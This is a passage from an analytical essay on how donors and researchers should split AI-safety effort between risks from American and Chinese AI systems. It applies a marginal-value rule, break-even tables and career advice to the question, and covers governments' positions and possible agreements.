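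The Chinese government is also not yet convinced. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that officials have moved AI safety much higher on the agenda without deciding what they think of it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-linked think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she also expects that Beijing would restrict access to information instead of sharing what had happened.

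Even if China's leaders were convinced of the risk, they would have to work through rival ministries. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the industry ministry handles industry standards, while the foreign ministry and a Party commission handle international governance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has a single body with the technical testing ability, national security authority, and other powers that a dialogue needs.

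The United States can also move fast when the president already has the legal power, as it did when it suddenly restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. A limit on training would be harder to impose, since it would probably need Congress to act and would face challenges in court.

If both governments were equally convinced of the risk, there is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that China would restrict public AI services first. The odds are closer to even for restricting training inside companies, because neither country has shown that it can do so. The comparison is also of limited use to outsiders, because they have little influence over whether Xi becomes convinced. They can more easily help by preparing tests and draft standards that Zhou's working group could adopt if he were.

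### Who should do which work

The fourth premise is true for most donors and most Americans. For a large donor's next million dollars, an 80 per cent chance that it holds seems reasonable, which is the figure assumed at the start. The first few million a year for translation, meetings in third countries and analysis of Chinese policy may well achieve more than another grant in Berkeley, but there are too few qualified people to use hundreds of millions. For a Chinese safety researcher with an offer from the Shanghai laboratory, the chance is closer to 25 per cent, because few foreigners could do that job and an American employer could find someone else.

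| Background | Well placed for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| American without Chinese | Federal and state policy, outside evaluation | Political resistance |
| American fluent in Chinese | Analysis of Chinese policy, support for official talks | Long stays in China may cost a clearance |
| Chinese citizen with technical training | Research and standards at Chinese laboratories and companies | Few full-time safety jobs |
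| Chinese citizen with policy training | Think tanks and universities that advise ministries | Little room to set the agenda |
| Citizen of a third country | Joint research and unofficial meetings | Less influence in either capital |
| Rich Chinese citizen | Scholarships and research that foreigners cannot fund | State approval |

Americans who speak Chinese face the hardest choice, because the experience that makes them useful may keep them out of government jobs. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at think tanks that study Chinese AI to require a security clearance, so someone with long experience in China can still advise officials from outside government. Someone who wants a job in the US government could study Chinese at home or in Taiwan and avoid employers with links to the Chinese state. 80,000 Hours expects work for those employers to cause more trouble than work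 for foreign media in China.

Chinese citizens who want to advise their government have the best chance if they studied at a leading Chinese university, ideally computer science followed by public policy. Lawyers with some technical knowledge can work for AI developers. DeepSeek, for example, has advertised for an "AGI Legal Counsel". A Chinese researcher already abroad may do better to stay in a Western or Singaporean laboratory and work with colleagues in China, especially if American scrutiny would make it difficult to return.

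Western developers are well known and well regarded in China, so a testing method published by Anthropic or OpenAI may get attention there that one from a campaign group would not. Concordia can rate Chinese models from its base in Beijing, in both Chinese and English, which would be difficult for an American nonprofit. A funder without Chinese-speaking staff could support organisations that already have access in China, but it would need independent advice to judge whether a private meeting in Beijing had achieved anything.

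## How to divide the next unit of effort

Suppose that 1,000 people work full-time on the danger from American AI systems and 100 on the danger from Chinese ones. A planner who could reassign all 1,100 would look for the best overall split. A donor who can pay for one more person takes the others as given and asks where that person would remove the most risk. If the best split were five to one, most people should work on the United States, but the next 100 should all work on China, because that would bring the numbers to 1,000 and 200. Hardly anyone is in the planner's position, so it is usually more useful to know where the next person would reduce risk most than to know the best overall split.

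### The marginal-value rule

Philanthropists already have a method for estimating that value. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while choosing causes for GiveWell Labs, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014. The good done by one extra person is the product of three factors:

- importance, the good done for each per cent of the problem solved
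- tractability, the per cent solved for each per cent increase in resources
- neglectedness, the per cent increase in resources that one extra person represents

For AI risk from one country, importance is the country's share of the total risk, *R*. If *E* people already work on it, one more raises the effort by a fraction 1/*E*. Let *T* be the share of the country's present risk that a doubling of effort would remove. 80,000 Hours adopted a definition of this kind when it revised its method. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage from an easy problem and 1 per cent from a hard one. The rule follows in three steps:

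1. Raising effort from *E* to *E*′ takes log₂(*E*′/*E*) doublings, which together remove *RT* log₂(*E*′/*E*) of the risk.
2. For one extra person, this is very close to 1.44*RT*/*E*.
3. The 1.44 is the same for both countries, so a comparison needs only *RT*/*E*.

The marginal value of effort aimed at a country is therefore its share of the risk, times tractability, divided by the effort already there.

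The rule assumes that each doubling removes the same proportion of today's risk, so going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 200 to 400. The discussion under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a reason to expect this. If the effort needed to solve a problem is unknown and could be anything from very little to a great deal, each doubling has about the same chance of being enough. One participant calls the assumption "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the problem works. The assumption can't hold indefinitely, since ten doublings that each removed a tenth of today's risk would leave none.

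### When the next person should work on China

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent, with 10 percentage points from American systems and 2 from Chinese ones. The United States then accounts for five-sixths of the risk, about the share in Gan's full-speed race. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on either country's risk removes a tenth of that risk. If 1,000 people already work on the American risk, one more lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 70,000. If 100 work on the Chinese risk, one more lowers it by about one in 35,000, or twice as much, because the Chinese risk is a fifth the size but has only a tenth as many people working on it.

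If work on China is a quarter as tractable, the next person there achieves half as much as the next person working on the United States. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes the same comparison by adding scores, on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. The United States scores 1.4 points for its larger risk, and China scores 2 for having fewer people working on it. That puts China 0.6 points ahead, but subtracting 1.2 for lower tractability leaves it 0.6 behind.

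The break-even point is the tractability that work on China needs, as a percentage of tractability in the United States, for the next unit to do equal good in both:

| US share of the risk | 3 times as much effort on the US | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 75% | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| 83% | 167% | 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 633% | 190% | 63% |

Above the break-even point, the next unit of effort should go to China. The ten-to-one ratio roughly matches 80,000 Hours' old guesses about how many people work in AI governance. Counts of research papers suggest a much smaller ratio, and philanthropic funding suggests a much larger one, so donors and researchers may need to use different columns.

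The risk shares also need correcting because Gan counts only the first catastrophe, even where the other country would have caused one later. After this correction, his totals imply that making the leader's programme 1 per cent less hazardous each month would lower total risk about 6.2 times as much as doing the same for the follower's. With ten times as much effort on the United States, the break-even point would rise from 50 to 62 per cent.

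A tractability of a quarter is a plausible guess for many people but too generous for some. The same post on tractability argues that, among problems people seriously consider working on, the easiest is usually no more than 100 times as tractable as the hardest. Preventing a catastrophe from American AI is much the same problem as preventing one from Chinese AI, so their tractability should normally differ by far less. Legal barriers are an exception. One reply gives the example of an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China that a foreign donor can't carry out because of funding rules. For a foreigner who wants to fund a Chinese AI safety charity directly, tractability may be close to zero.

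Few people work on China, and that may be a reason for caution. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak guide to marginal impact when other people share one's values, are well informed and act fairly rationally. Most large Western funders of AI safety fit that description, so another Western funder should suspect that they had reasons for staying out. Rich Chinese citizens mostly have other priorities, so their absence is weaker evidence about whether the work is possible. A Chinese donor therefore has more reason to see the neglect as an opportunity.

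Calculations like these can also hide the author's preference. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in rough estimates, calls this "conclusion-laundering". If the US share is five-sixths, someone who prefers to work on China can choose an effort ratio of 30, so that the work needs only 17 per cent tractability, while someone who prefers Washington can choose a ratio of three, which raises the requirement to 167 per cent. A break-even table makes such a choice easier to spot than a single estimate does.

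### Adding spillovers

Work aimed at one country also changes the risk from the other. Let *x* be how much a person working on the United States reduces Chinese risk, compared with a person working on China. Let *y* be the same comparison for a person working on China and American risk. The new break-even point is the old one multiplied by (1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*). Starting from 50 per cent, it moves as follows:

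| Spillover | *x* | *y* | Break-even tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| US work also reduces Chinese risk | 0.25 | 0 | 67% |
| China work also reduces American risk | 0 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| US work adds to Chinese risk | −0.25 | 0 | 40% |

An American who publishes a safety test that Chinese developers adopt has a positive *x*. It could exceed 1, in which case that person should stay in the United States however tractable work in China is. A campaigner who wins votes by presenting AI safety as a way to beat China may have a negative *x*. The value of *y* is probably small for most jobs, because lowering the break-even point to 38 per cent would require a person working on China to be a quarter as good at reducing American risk as someone working on it directly. The main exception is work on an agreement, which reduces both risks.

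### What a longer lead changes

A longer US lead affects all three terms of the rule. It can raise the American share of the risk, because Chinese systems reach dangerous capabilities later. It can make work in the United States more tractable by giving developers time to be careful. It can also draw more people and money to the United States, which lowers the value of the next unit of effort there.

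Suppose the lead grows from six months to 12. The US share rises from five-sixths to nine-tenths (an 8 per cent increase), and tractability in the United States rises by 25 per cent. If US effort stays the same, the next unit of US effort is worth 35 per cent more. If effort grows by 20 per cent, the next unit is worth about 13 per cent more, and if effort grows by half, it is worth 10 per cent less. A longer lead can therefore raise or lower the value of the next unit, depending on whether effort grows more slowly or more quickly than the opportunities.

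The next unit of effort in China becomes 40 per cent less valuable, because China's share of the risk drops from a sixth to a tenth. So work in the United States can become more attractive relative to work in China even if the next unit of effort in the United States achieves less than before.

How much a lead raises tractability depends on how much of it developers use for safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei suggested that a United States two years ahead might use six months to make its systems safe. Using the same quarter of a six-month lead would give about six and a half weeks, which is close to the delay Anthropic has since imposed on its next model. Tractability doesn't rise if American developers use none of the extra time for safety. If they use it well, the risk from American systems falls, so the US share of the risk may be smaller than it was with a shorter lead.

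The lead also affects the chance of an agreement, but people disagree about whether it raises or lowers it. LawAI published a commentary arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, because both powers can then get transformative AI at around the same time. Anthropic argues that the United States has the best prospects for engaging China on safety when it is far ahead. Gan's example of a joint pause partly supports both views, since the agreement lasts longer if both countries expect equal control over advanced AI, but also if the United States has more compute.

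A longer lead could also make war either more or less likely. 80,000 Hours cites power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant country. If the theory is right, a longer lead would make war less likely. But scholars dispute it, and a country that is losing hope of catching up may also attack.

### A lead of three months or three years

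With a three-month lead, both countries would reach dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. If the United States accounted for 60 per cent of the risk and received ten times as much effort as China, the next unit of effort would be better used on China as long as work there was more than 15 per cent as tractable. If American developers used a quarter of the lead to be more cautious, they would have about three extra weeks. Safety methods that take almost no time would still be useful, and so would anything that slowed both countries together.

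A three-year lead would give American developers nine months at the same rate. In Gan's model, a follower three years behind would not enter the dangerous phase until the leader had finished an 18-month race. If that put the US share at 95 per cent, work on China would have to be almost twice as tractable as work on the United States. If the danger continued after the first arrival, the Chinese systems would still matter, but people could wait to work on them unless their training takes years.

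### When one side's behaviour changes

Suppose that one reckless American company accounts for 6 of the 10 American points in the illustrative 12 per cent risk. If it adopts strict safeguards and its contribution falls to 1 point, the American total falls to 5, and the next person working on the United States achieves half as much as before. The next person working on China achieves as much as before, but this is now four times as much as in the United States instead of twice.

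This is a reason to send the next person to China, but not to move the people already working on the reformed company. If the company behaves well because of outside evaluators, removing them could bring the old risk back. *RT*/*E* measures what one more person would add, but the loss from removing half the existing staff could be much larger.

A lasting Chinese lead would change the calculation, but a few weeks in first place on a benchmark hardly would, because what matters is who leads when dangerous capabilities appear. If the risk shares reversed, so that China accounted for five-sixths of the risk, the next unit of effort there would do 50 times as much good as in the United States at equal tractability. China would then be the better choice unless work there was less than 2 per cent as tractable. Foreign donors might still be unable to spend money in China, but they could instead fund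 an international agreement or defences that work against anyone's AI.

The possibility of a Chinese lead affects today's choice, because the share of five-sixths assumes an American lead. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States leads when the danger arrives, and that the shares reverse if it doesn't. The expected US share is then 70 per cent, and the break-even point falls from 50 per cent to 23 per cent.

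### Work that needs a team or years of training

The rule can badly overvalue the first few people in a small field. Suppose negotiators need a team of 30 specialists to design inspections of data centres, and only ten exist. An eleventh may achieve nothing alone, while 20 more could make a treaty possible. One of the replies about tractability makes the same point about COVID-19 vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given anyone an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

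In such cases, it is better to value the whole team. In the illustration, 20 more people working on the United States would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, so completing the team would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that. A donor who can pay for only five specialists should ask how much funding them would raise the chance that someone else pays for the other 15. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a more general version of the framework for problems like this one. According to the EA Forum, it replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of more work, so an extra person can add more than the previous one.

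Anyone choosing expertise that takes years to build needs forecasts of all three terms, because today's values will be out of date when the training ends. Suppose dangerous capabilities are as likely to appear in 2028 as in the mid-2030s, and the United States has an 80 per cent chance of leading at the earlier date and a 65 per cent chance at the later one. If the risk shares again reverse under a Chinese lead, the expected Chinese share is 30 per cent at the earlier date and 40 per cent at the later one.

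A student who starts learning Chinese now and becomes influential in the 2030s has a 50 per cent chance of being in time, so they can work on an expected 20 per cent of the risk. An experienced American adviser who is useful at both dates can work on the average US share, 65 per cent. With ten times as much effort on the United States as on China, the student still does more good if work on China is at least a third as tractable as work on the United States. But other students may also choose China. If effort on China triples relative to effort on the United States by the 2030s, the two kinds of work would have to be about equally tractable for the student to do as much good as the adviser.

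If specialists are trained too late, governments can't make up for it by spending more once serious negotiations begin. That is the best argument for supporting some Chinese specialists now, even if the next grant would achieve more in Washington this year.

### Four positions and what would change them

People who would concentrate effort on the United States base their case on its share of the risk and on how tractable the work is there. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress's top priority must be to rein in frontier laboratories and pause advanced development. She said this could not wait until 2027. Scott Alexander argues for more modest rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

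People who hold this position would change their minds only if they gave up the premise that a lead leaves room for caution. Rohit Krishnan's reply to Alexander, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, adds that it is unclear whether regulation would lengthen or shorten the lead. Better security could stop Chinese developers from benefiting from American research, but companies already guard models worth billions. If safety rules eliminated most of the lead, the United States could no longer reduce its own risk without losing the frontier to China. Evidence that most of the remaining danger came from Chinese systems would also undermine this position.

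Anthropic and Amodei want to extend the lead, which they expect to make it easier for the United States to be cautious. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He proposed export controls to create a margin, but admitted the plan might be futile. By September 2026 he was urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

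This position depends on American developers or their government spending the extra months on safety. If they would only use the time to race further ahead, its supporters should work on American rules first. The position also assumes that extending the lead won't reduce cooperation with China too much. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A sufficiently aggressive attempt to extend the lead might therefore provoke retaliation that shortens it.

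80,000 Hours supports building capacity in China, alongside policy work in the United States, because few people do it. It says a person will have a large impact only if four conditions hold: they are in the right place at the right time, they have the judgement to push decisions in a good direction, AI matters as much as people fear, and the coordination problem can be solved but would not be solved without deliberate effort. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four holding would be one in 16. A person who takes this view rejects the premise that the next unit of effort achieves at least as much in the United States as in China. They should accept the premise if they learn that the field in China is small mainly because of barriers they can't overcome.

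Others would put an agreement with China first. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that the two countries are competing but warn the United States against unmitigated confrontation, and present an AI deal as a possible legacy for Trump. Under the rule, even a small chance of success can justify such work. An agreement addresses all 12 points of risk in the illustration. If 100 people are working on an agreement, the next person does more good by joining them than by working only on the United States, provided the agreement work is at least 8 per cent as tractable.

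Supporters of this position might have to give up the idea that neither country can make the world safe alone if it became clear that the first careful developer could protect everyone from later systems. They should also reconsider if inspectors could not detect cheating in time, because tractability might then fall below 8 per cent. A president could combine two of the positions by offering China an agreement first and tightening chip controls only if Beijing refused. A donor or researcher cannot control that sequence and has to prepare for either outcome.

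### Work in third countries

Third countries are unlikely to produce many of the most dangerous systems soon, so work there is valuable mostly for its effect on American and Chinese developers. Some of these countries supply equipment that both need. Anthropic credits companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with much of the chip technology behind the American lead. Governments in Southeast Asia can decide what Chinese companies may rent from local data centres, and the 80,000 Hours guide to China notes that the European Union and the United Kingdom may have influence through global regulation and, in some cases, laboratories on their territory. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that other countries could lose their say over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. A person in The Hague who understands chipmaking equipment might do more good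 than another generalist in Washington. Someone in a country without such influence over either power would usually do better to join an international project or work on defences at home.
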